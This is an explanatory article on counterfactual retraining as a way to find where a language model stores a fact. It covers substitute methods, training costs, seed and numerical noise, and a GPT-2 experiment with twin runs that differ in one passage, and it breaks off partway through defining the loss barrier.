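# Counterfactual retraining for finding where a language model stores a fact, and the substitutes for it

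## The experiment with two training runs

Counterfactual retraining is a way of finding out what a piece of training data did to a machine-learning model. Researchers train the model a second time on data that lack the piece or have something else in its place, keep everything else the same, and compare the two results. For a language model, the piece might be a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In principle, the comparison could show how the fact changed the model's output and which of the model's internal numbers changed because of it. Retraining a large model for every fact of interest would cost far too much, so most research on the question relies on substitutes.

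### Some vocabulary

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them, and they start out random. At each step the training program takes a small set of passages, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimizer step then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest optimizer the new weights are $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size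 of the move. The optimizers common in language modelling also keep running averages of past gradients, and these averages together with the weights make up the optimizer state.

A seed is the number the program uses to generate its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the passages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and training can resume from it if the program also saved the optimizer state. The training runs in *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) were tiny by current standards. Each trained a copy of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 9,536 steps on batches of 256 rows, each 1,024 tokens long.

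### The definition

Let $A$ be the whole training procedure, meaning the model's design, the optimizer, the learning rate, and the number of steps. Given data $D$ and a seed $s$, it returns the trained weights $A(D, s)$. Let $D'$ be a copy of $D$ that differs in one fact. The experiment is to compute both $A(D, s)$ and $A(D', s)$.

To compare behaviour, one also needs a probe $f$, which turns a set of weights into a number. It might be the probability that the model puts on "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is". The behavioural effect of the change is then

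$$f(A(D', s)) - f(A(D, s)),$$

and the parameter effect is

$$A(D', s) - A(D, s).$$

The behavioural effect is a single number, while the parameter effect has one number for each of the model's parameters. If the parameter effect is zero everywhere, the two models are identical, so every behavioural effect is also zero. The reverse doesn't hold, since two models can have quite different weights and still give the same answer.

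When $D'$ lacks exactly one training example, the behavioural effect is the leave-one-out effect. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, takes this as the direct counterfactual definition of an example's contribution. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a slightly more general notation that gives each example an importance weight, so deleting an example means reducing its weight from one to zero. Several of the substitutes use this notation to work out how the output responds to a very small change in a weight, without reducing it to zero.

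Both runs have to use the same seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can yield different models, because the starting weights and the batches vary. With two different seeds, the comparison would mix that variation with the effect of the fact. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that fixing the seed also determines which question the experiment answers. With $s$ fixed, the experiment measures what the data did to this particular model, while averaging over many seeds gives the effect on a typical new model from the same procedure. Both are reasonable to measure, and the results can differ. Averaging can also hide effects, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues find training examples that drastically change the spread of outcomes across runs without necessarily moving the mean.

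Keeping the data order fixed takes care when $D'$ is shorter than $D$. If every passage after the deleted one moves up a place, every later batch changes. *LoRIF* (2026) describes small paired runs that avoid this by deleting the example from its own batch, which shrinks from eight passages to seven, and leaving the other batches unchanged. Speck and Shepard overwrote one row of one batch, so even the batch size stayed the same.

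### One fact, many documents

To make $D'$ differ in one fact, the researcher has to decide which text to alter, because there is no clear boundary around the documents that carry the fact. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Paris, capital of, France), but it doesn't appear in that form in the training text. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) counted 31,535 sentences containing both Paris and France in the training text of the early language model BERT, which consists of English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Many of those sentences presumably have nothing to do with capitals (Paris and Germany share 3,042 sentences in the same text), and a phrase like "the French capital, on the Seine" conveys the fact without naming either Paris or France.

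Suppose $D'$ lacks one sentence, "Paris is the capital of France", on one web page. The behavioural effect is whatever that sentence added on top of all the others, which is probably close to nothing. This doesn't show that the fact had no effect. If any one of a thousand sentences is enough to teach the fact, each leave-one-out effect is zero and the thousand effects add up to zero, yet deleting all thousand sentences removes the fact. Standard influence functions (estimates of the leave-one-out effect that need no retraining) miss this case because they score a group of examples by summing the individual scores, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) sets out.

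Deleting every statement of the fact comes closer to what most people mean by the question. It shows how the model would answer if no document had stated the fact outright. But the deletion can remove other facts too, because a sentence that gives the capital often gives the population and the river as well. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a general recipe for experiments of this kind and warns that removing large sets of documents also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics. Editing a few tokens is more precise, but the paper notes that such an edit may be too small to have an effect.

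One can also keep the sentences and replace Paris with another city, such as Lyon, in every statement of the fact. This tests whether the model repeats what its training text states. The result is easy to interpret, because hardly anything else in the data would lead a model to name Lyon. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace outputs back to training data, uses examples of this sort. In one, the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada instead of Italy. But the swap both removes a true statement and adds a false one, so a drop in the probability of "Paris" may be due as much to the added Lyon as to the missing Paris. Replacing every mention of Paris in the data, including those in sentences about the Eiffel Tower, would mostly just rename the city.

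All of these edits leave in place the documents that merely imply the fact, and a model can learn the fact from those. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that were further trained only on distances and compass directions between a few unnamed places and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One of the unnamed places was Paris. The models did well at identifying the places when asked directly. GPT-3.5's earlier training had included plenty of text about Paris, so the result doesn't show that hints could replace every plain statement of a fact, but it does show that a search for the words "Paris" and "capital" won't find every document that matters.

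People who try to remove facts from finished models face the same difficulty. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a removal "superficial" if it leaves other facts that imply the target, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites later work in which erased facts persisted through logical associations and paraphrases. Nadkarni and colleagues took one stretch of training and replaced every document that named both the subject and the object of a fact. The models still learned many of the facts, perhaps partly from earlier training text.

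The choice of probe matters about as much as the choice of edit. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model that had memorised a set of biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy on the relevant tokens. After further training on questions about half of the people, it still failed almost completely at questions about the other half. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 230 facts at 105 checkpoints, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. When the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was competent at another, the fact failed to appear in the other format by the expected checkpoint in 47.9 per cent of cases. A behavioural effect measured with one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on another.

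### Three meanings of "encode"

Whether the parameter effect directly answers the question of where a model stores a fact depends on what "the parameters that encode the fact" means. People use the phrase in at least three ways. They may mean the parameters that the fact's text changed during training, the parameters that the model needs to recall the fact, or the parameters that an editor can alter to change the answer.

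A toy model shows that the parameters changed by a fact's text can differ from those needed to recall the fact and from those an editor can use to change the answer. Let the output be $y = uv + c$. Suppose that training on other text set $u$, training on the fact's text set $v$, and $c$ stayed at zero. The fact's text changed only $v$, but recall needs both $u$ and $v$, since setting either to zero makes the output zero. An editor can produce any answer by changing $c$, which had no part in storing or recalling the fact.

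Real models behave in much the same way. Changing one batch changes the next set of weights, which changes the next gradient, and so on to the end of the run. The difference therefore spreads to parameters that have little to do with the text's content. Speck and Shepard found that a passage of random characters moved the final weights about as far as fluent prose did.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about which parameters recall needs. They trained existing models further on invented facts about films, then transplanted selected weights back into the original models. One route to the answer ran through the last token of the prompt. It used feed-forward weights (which process each position separately) and output weights from a model that had seen the fact. Its attention weights, which move information between positions, could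 come from a model that had seen only text of the same form without the fact. So recall can depend on weights that training on the fact itself did not need to change. This route was much stronger in the two newer models they tested than in the two older ones.

A model may need different parameters to recall the same fact in different question formats. Elhelo and colleagues searched for small groups of components whose removal would impair recall of one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in one 7-billion-parameter model, removing such a group cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 per cent, and by at most 8 per cent on other facts or other formats. Because the search favoured groups that had little effect on other formats, the result shows that separate groups exist, but not that the formats share no components.

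Of the substitutes, editing is the weakest guide to where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which garbles the subject in the prompt, restores the model's internal signals at one layer from a clean run, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Then they edited the fact at various layers with ROME, a method that rewrites one association in a layer's feed-forward weights. The edits worked almost everywhere, with an average score above 96 per cent at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8. Tracing tests signals rather than weights, so it is only a proxy for what recall needs,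 but if editing success were closely tied to what recall needs, the tracing result would surely have explained more of the variance. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, got a similar result for truthfulness, which is a general behaviour rather than a fact. With the best possible edit, 16 attention heads picked at random often worked as well as 16 chosen by a standard method.

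A mismatch can also arise because the weights that took up a fact early in training need not be the ones in use at the end. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the components that a task relied on while they trained two models further, and found that these components changed even for tasks the models had already mastered. The feed-forward parts, which other researchers associate with factual knowledge, changed much less than the attention parts, so the drift may be mild for facts.

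### What stands in for the experiment

Elazar and colleagues call intervention the classic way to show causation. Here that means retraining the model on data with altered co-occurrence counts and measuring its predictions. They judged this "highly impractical" with large models and corpora, so they applied causal inference to the answers of existing models instead. They also note that one can't easily avoid retraining by erasing a particular subject–object pair from a finished model. Their judgement still holds for large models, though researchers have since run the experiment on small ones.

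The substitutes differ in whether they estimate the change in the model's parameters or the change in its output. Influence functions involve both. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* gives a formula in which $g_i$ is the gradient for training example $i$ and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The product $H^{-1} g_i$ approximates the change in the parameters from reweighting the example, and multiplying it by the gradient of the probe converts this into a change in output. Most users keep only the change in output.

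| Substitute | What researchers compute | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the finished model | An influence function, from gradients and curvature at the final weights | Behavioural, by way of an approximate parameter effect |
| Recorded course of training | How an example's influence carries through the steps of the run, as in the method of Ilyas and Engstrom | Mainly behavioural, for that particular run |
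| Causal inference over many facts | How answers vary with the training text across facts, after adjustment for other causes, as in Elazar and colleagues | Behavioural, as an average over facts |
| Changes to the finished weights | How answers change after someone removes, transplants or rewrites some weights | Neither; the result bears on which weights recall needs or an editor can use |

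## What the experiment costs and how much of its result is noise

### The arithmetic of one run

The cost of a training run depends mostly on how big the model is and how much text it reads. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations as

$$C \approx 6PT,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and computing the gradient takes about four operations more.

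The rule gives about $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ operations for each of Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs, which trained 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens and took 9.8 hours. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) mentions ten 7-billion-parameter models of Meta's Llama 2 design that another group trained on 210 billion tokens each. Each of those runs takes $8.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations by the same rule, nearly 5,000 times as many. Even so, 210 billion tokens is a short run for a model of that size. OLMo 2, an open model family, has a version with only one billion parameters that was trained on 4 trillion tokens, according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

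Companies rarely publish parameter and token counts for their leading closed models, so for a frontier model it's easier to work backwards from money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars for the research institute Epoch AI with the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}.$$

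The cost estimates assume that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the computation in training, has a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, that ordinary training uses 15 to 35 per cent of that speed, and that a GPU costs \$1.50 to \$3.00 an hour. At 25 per cent and \$2, one GPU-hour yields about $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and \$100 million buys $4.5 \times 10^{25}$.

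| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Cost at \$2 an hour and 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.5 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ | \$4 |
| Llama 2 design, short run | 7 billion | 210 billion | $8.8 \times 10^{21}$ | \$20,000 |
| The same size, long run | 7 billion | 4 trillion | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | \$380,000 |
| Frontier model, price assumed | unpublished | unpublished | $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ | \$100 million |

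Other values within the two ranges would make the first three costs about 0.5 to 2.5 times these figures. Small models tend to use the hardware less efficiently than the formula assumes, so the \$4 estimate is probably too low.

### What companies pay for a final run

The \$100 million in the table is a round number for illustration. In March 2026, Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about \$500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. That total covers several models, including GPT-4.5. It is a tenth of the roughly \$5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year, most of which went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less, \$141 million and \$216 million over recent twelve-month periods, with about 23 and 12 per cent respectively going to final runs.

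The relevant cost of counterfactual retraining is that of the final training run, since whoever trains the second model already has the recipe. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put the final run of GPT-4 at \$40 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at \$30 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about \$800 million. They also found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the most expensive would reach about \$1 billion by the start of 2027. Retraining a frontier model to answer a question about one fact would therefore probably cost between tens of millions of dollars and a billion.

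### From one fact to every document

One pair of runs tests one alteration. Testing $N$ documents separately takes $N + 1$ runs, because the same unaltered run can serve as the comparison for every altered one.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model that is small by current standards. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which by the rule took $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The dataset contains 332 million documents, and the run used about 89 per cent of it. Leaving out each of the documents used in turn would take nearly 300 million runs and cost about \$2.6 trillion at the prices in the table.

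To reduce computation, each altered run can start from the last checkpoint before the document appears. If documents arrive in random order, this halves the work on average. It helps much less when many documents state the same fact. If a thousand of them are scattered at random through the data, the first will typically appear about a thousandth of the way in, so nearly the whole run has to be repeated.

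### Why the same data can give different models

The calculation so far assumes that one pair per question is enough. But a different seed gives a different model, because it changes the starting weights and the order of the batches. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also lists dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

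PolyPythias is the most useful public resource on how much the seed matters. It extends Pythia, an open suite of language models, to fifty training runs: ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code, settings and source text. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. The individual answers were not. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

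$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Between models that differed only in seed, $\kappa$ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is one in four, that corresponds to the same answer on 62.5 per cent of questions. Two models with the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the test.

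This matters because a probe for one fact is much more like a single question than an average score. The figure probably overstates the problem for well-known facts such as the capital of France, where agreement should be much better. These small models often guess, and the seed presumably changes guesses most easily.

Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss, and they were the only runs of the fifty whose accuracy on some task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. If this happened to only one model in a pair, the comparison would be worthless. It is also hard to save money by stopping such runs early, because Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to reliably predict poor final performance from statistics of the weights.

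Fixing the seed doesn't quite guarantee identical runs either, because computers round after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a binary example in which the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order, in both 32-bit and 16-bit formats.

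A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial sums. In some programs, each lane adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, names this as a common cause of nondeterminism in training. A different order at first changes only the last digits of the sum, but this alters the next gradient, and the two runs drift apart from there. Repeated runs of OLMo 2 have also produced different results.

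Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two remedies. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and a bitwise-reproducible program also gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. PyTorch, widely used software for training neural networks, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

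To get the same bits on different hardware, Donaghy and colleagues had to fix the order of every sum and the way each operation rounds. They also replaced the random-number generators, since different chips turn the same seed into different numbers. On their cluster of 48 GPUs, training ran at about a fifth of the speed of optimised PyTorch. DeepSeek reports deterministic training with "minimal performance overhead". The two results are compatible because most of the slowdown seems to come from matching results across different hardware, which isn't necessary when both halves of a pair are trained on identical machines. Speck and Shepard checked that all four of their runs for each seed had the same weights just before the altered batch.

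### A difference between distributions

If the code is fully deterministic and both runs share a seed, anyone who repeats the pair will get exactly the same difference, but it is still only one sample. The fact may help recall with this seed and make no difference with another, and altering an irrelevant document would also have changed the final model a little.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the experiment should have a different target. They treat a training run as a random sample from the models that the procedure could produce. In the notation used earlier, let $F_D$ be the distribution of $f(A(D, s))$ when the seed $s$ is random. The influence of the change from $D$ to $D'$ is then

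$$\Delta(F_D, F_{D'}),$$

where $\Delta$ is some measure of how two distributions differ. It could be the difference in means, which is just the behavioural effect averaged over seeds. It could also be the difference in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

Whether we compare mean predictions or whole distributions can matter a good deal. Imagine that every model trained on $D$ gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, while half of those trained on $D'$ give it 0.2 and half give it 1.0. The mean is still 0.6, but with the altered text the answer varies by chance from one training run to the next. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show something similar in a toy problem, where a model fits a curve to a few dozen points. The point whose removal most shifted the average prediction was not the one whose removal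 most changed the distribution.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same idea to defend leave-one-out retraining, which they call "not broken, just noisy". Earlier work had found that estimates of an example's influence often failed to match the result of retraining without it, and some researchers blamed the estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that deleting one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so a handful of retrained models can't reveal the shift, and even a good estimate will look bad when compared with them. Their experiments used small networks on tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete and recognising handwritten digits, so the case for language models rests mostly on their reasoning, which seems sound.

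### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. For each seed, take the difference between the two runs on the probe. Let $\delta$ be the true mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. To detect the effect with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it's there) at the 5 per cent significance level, one needs approximately

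$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Suppose removing some documents lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then $\delta = 0.5$ and $n \approx 31.4$, so the experiment takes about 32 pairs, or 64 runs. The exact figure is 34 pairs, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the data. If the differences follow a bell curve, a single pair would give the wrong sign about three times in ten. The researcher also couldn't tell how reliable that result was, because one pair doesn't show how much the difference varies between seeds.

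At the prices in the table, 64 runs of the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about \$1.3 million for the short version and \$24 million for the long one. For a \$100 million frontier model, the same number of runs would cost \$6.4 billion, more than OpenAI's estimated research compute budget for all of 2024. Testing $N$ documents this way takes $32(N + 1)$ runs.

Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of pairs needed, so very small effects are impractical to detect even in small models. With eight seeds, Speck and Shepard had 80 per cent power only for differences larger than about 1.16 standard deviations. Large effects need far fewer pairs. If deleting every statement of a fact lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 with each seed, four or five pairs would be enough. The hardest effect to detect is that of leaving out one document among thousands that say the same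 thing.

Using the same seed for both runs in a pair may reduce the noise, but how much is uncertain. If the two runs' results have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the paired differences have variance $2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$. With a correlation of 0.9, the experiment would need a tenth as many pairs as with no correlation. The two runs are nearly identical for a short time after the alteration, so $\rho$ should be high. It may fall over a long run, and the size of the drop presumably depends on the probe.

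Running more pairs is less helpful for measuring the parameter effect. A researcher can average the probability of "Paris" over seeds because the word means the same thing in every model, but parameter number 5,000 may do different jobs in models with different seeds. Speck and Shepard point out that one can reorder GPT-2's attention heads, along with the weights that read from them, without changing any predictions. So a researcher can't just average the weight changes from 32 pairs to locate the fact. Using the same starting weights in every pair and varying only the data order might help, but the researcher would still have to make 124 million comparisons. At the 5 per cent level, about six million parameters would look significant by chance.

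### What an outsider lacks

Enough money for the runs doesn't make the experiment possible on somebody else's model. The researcher also needs:

- the exact training data, to find and change the documents that carry the fact;
- the order in which the model read them, including how the program packed documents into passages;
- the optimizer state at each checkpoint;
- deterministic code and a record of the software and hardware, so that an unaltered rerun gives back the original model.

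Without the last of these, an experimenter can still train both models in the pair from scratch and ignore the released weights. That is a good experiment on a new model made from the same recipe, but it doesn't show what the fact did to the released one.

Several open suites supply much of the list. Donaghy and colleagues write that the developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia released the weights, data and recipe. PolyPythias adds the shuffled data for each seed and 154 checkpoints per run. At 160 million parameters, it also includes runs that vary only the starting weights or only the data order, so their effects can be separated. But Donaghy and colleagues say that none of the four suites they name allows an outsider to reproduce the training bit for bit. They developed a rival model and so have an interest in making this claim, but it follows from the way computers round numbers.

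OPEN-1B comes closest to supplying everything the experiment needs. Gensyn released the full dataset, the training code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of files, not on the number of GPUs, and the checkpointed optimizer state is precise enough to reconstruct the running averages exactly. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches. Because the unaltered run already exists, an experimenter with the same reproducible code would pay for only the altered run in the first pair. The original run used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, which would cost \$64,000 at \$2 per GPU-hour. The released run used a single seed, so every further pair would need two new runs.

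Gensyn's model has two drawbacks for research on facts. Gensyn didn't remove near-duplicates that appear in both of its main web collections, so an experimenter who deletes a document would have to look for copies. The model also has less factual knowledge than comparable models, because it was trained on a tenth as much text as the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It scored 8.1 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and OLMo 2 scored 16.1.

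## Twin runs that differ in one passage

The GPT-2 run at the top of the cost table is cheap enough to repeat dozens of times. Speck and Shepard trained 32 such models and compared runs that differ in one row of one batch to find out what a single passage does to a language model. Their experiment is very close to the ideal one.

### Thirty-two runs and three passages

For each of eight seeds, Speck and Shepard trained four models on the same web text in the same order. One run used the data unchanged. In the other three, a new row replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. The new row was 1,024 tokens long, with a 194-token passage in the middle. The surrounding 830 tokens were the same in every altered run.

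The three altered runs differed only in the passage. The first passage is about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who joins the Beatles in 1962 and plays on nineteen of their recordings. The second is about Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964. The third is a string of random keyboard characters. Harrington's full name never occurs in the training text, while Nicol's occurs four times, three of them in one article.

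The four runs with a given seed were identical to the last bit until the insertion. Inserting either prose passage changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2 per cent of the gradient's length, and the sizes of the two changes differed by only 0.14 per cent. Inserting the random characters caused a change about 10 per cent larger.

Comparing a model with its unaltered twin is a misleading way to measure what it learned from the Harrington passage. The twin kept the original row, so the two runs differ in all 1,024 tokens and not just in the passage. Altered runs also drift away from their twins in ways unrelated to what the passage said. At the end of training, one group of altered runs differed from their twins by 0.052 nats (a unit explained below) on a passage they had never seen, with the same sign for all eight seeds. That comparison alone might lead someone to conclude that the models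 had learned a text that wasn't in their data.

So Speck and Shepard compared altered runs with each other. Let $L(r, p)$ be the average loss per token of run $r$ on passage $p$. For the Harrington passage $p_H$, the effect is

$$L(r_N, p_H) - L(r_H, p_H),$$

where $r_H$ is the run that trained on the Harrington passage and $r_N$ is the run with the same seed that trained on the Nicol passage. The result is positive if the run that saw the passage predicts it better. Whatever the two runs have in common, including the surrounding 830 tokens, largely cancels out. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the effect of the Nicol passage.

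### What the models learned from one exposure

Speck and Shepard measured loss in nats. The loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. A drop of 0.04 nats means that the probability rose by about 4 per cent, for example from 0.1 to 0.104.

| Passage | Advantage 50 steps later | Advantage at the end | Smallest effect detectable at the end |
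|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 nats | 0.010 nats ($p = 0.25$) | 0.025 nats |
| Nicol (real) | 0.044 nats | −0.009 nats ($p = 0.71$) | 0.079 nats |

Fifty steps after the exposure, the model that had seen a passage predicted it better than the other model did for all eight seeds. By the end, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect an advantage for either passage. The last column assumes 80 per cent statistical power.

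The evidence that the models lost what they had learned is stronger for the Harrington passage than for the Nicol passage. If the Harrington advantage had stayed at 0.039 nats, the experiment would very probably have detected it. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.009 to 0.028 nats for the final advantage, so it clearly shrank, though perhaps not to zero. The final Nicol results varied much more between seeds, and the corresponding interval, about −0.067 to 0.048 nats, includes the original advantage of 0.044. The Nicol result is therefore compatible with complete forgetting and, barely, with no forgetting.

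Speck and Shepard added this exploratory analysis after seeing the result of the main comparison, which concerned the weights. They scored the passage inside the same row where the model had met it, so the test measures how well the model predicts a particular text, not whether it could name Harrington's instrument in answer to a question. But the advantage grew by about a third when they counted only content words, so the models were learning more than the passage's grammar.

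Training a model on a fact only once is also unusual, and planting the fact repeatedly may well give a different result. One pair of passages cannot show whether models treat familiar or true statements differently from invented ones. Nicol was both real and present in the training text, so the comparison mixes truth with familiarity, and the two passages also differ in wording.

### How far the weights moved

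To measure the parameter effect, Speck and Shepard took the straight-line distance between the two sets of final weights,

$$\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)^2},$$

with one term in the sum for each of the 124 million parameters. An altered run ended up 235 units from its unaltered twin on average. Two unaltered runs with different seeds were 533 units apart. One row of text in one batch had thus moved the model 44.1 per cent as far as a change of seed.

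The passage's content made almost no difference to the distance. At every checkpoint that Speck and Shepard examined, the average distances for the three passages were within 2 per cent of each other, even though one passage was gibberish. This might be partly because all three altered runs shared the other 830 tokens of the new row. But an appendix lists distances averaging 225 between what appear to be runs with the same seed and different passages. If that reading is right, changing only the passage's 194 tokens moves the final weights nearly as far as changing the whole row.

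The timing also makes it hard to find the fact by comparing the twins' weights. Fifty steps after the exposure, when the models predicted the Harrington passage measurably better, the altered weights were only 1.4 units from the twin's. The distance was 220 by step 5,049 and 237 at the end. The weights kept moving apart while the advantage on the passage faded. Speck and Shepard warn against using weight displacement as a measure of influence, for instance to check whether a model has unlearned something, and their results support the warning.

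### Why a small change spreads

Two runs that differ slightly at one step usually don't come back together. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between their weights at step $t$. If both then train on the same batch with the simplest optimizer, the difference after the next step is approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $H_t$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Each entry of $H_t$ measures how much a change in one weight alters the gradient for another. Because many of these entries aren't zero, a difference in a few weights soon becomes a difference in nearly all of them.

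By the same formula, the difference can also grow. In a direction where the curvature is $\lambda$, every step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$. This factor is larger than one when the curvature is negative, meaning that the loss bends downwards, as at the top of a ridge. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = -0.5$, the factor is 1.05, and a hundred such steps enlarge the difference about 130 times. Strong positive curvature can also enlarge it, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous one did.

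Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this sensitivity by changing weights instead of data. They trained a small image classifier up to some step, made a copy, disturbed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on identical batches. At the start of training, disturbing a single weight was enough to make the two networks end up clearly different. The same disturbances had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. The growth they measured was not exponential, so the formula explains why differences can grow but not how fast. It also leaves out how Speck and Shepard's optimizer rescales each update.

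Another experiment by Kwok and colleagues helps to explain why gibberish and prose moved GPT-2 equally far. They took an image network already trained on one task, disturbed it at the start of training on another, and varied the size of the disturbance a thousandfold. The runs ended 39.4 apart after the smallest disturbance and 40.4 apart after the largest. Once two runs have separated, the distance between them seems to depend mostly on the training procedure and hardly at all on what separated them. The image network is a different kind of network from GPT-2, but the pattern is much the same.

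Even rounding errors may be enough to make twin runs diverge. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. Across repeated runs, this produced about as much variation in the finished models' performance as changing all the starting weights. They found the same in a small language model with an older, recurrent design.

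In the GPT-2 runs, Speck and Shepard measured the difference in training loss between each altered run and its twin at each step. The difference had fallen to about 0.00007 nats ten steps after the exposure, rose above 0.01 by step 300, and then declined to about 0.0015 over the rest of training. All three passages produced nearly the same curve.

### The loss barrier

Distance alone doesn't show whether two models differ in a way that matters. A weight may change a good deal with little effect on the output, or change slightly and have a large one. So Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier, which tests what happens when one blends the two sets of weights. It takes four steps:

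1. Take the final weights of the two models, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$.
2. Make a series of blends, $(1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.25$, every weight is three quarters of its value in the first model plus a quarter of its value in the second.
3. Run each blend on text that neither model trained on and record its average loss $\ell$.
4. Compare each loss with the corresponding point on a straight line between the losses of the two original models. The barrier is the largest excess.

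In symbols, the barrier is

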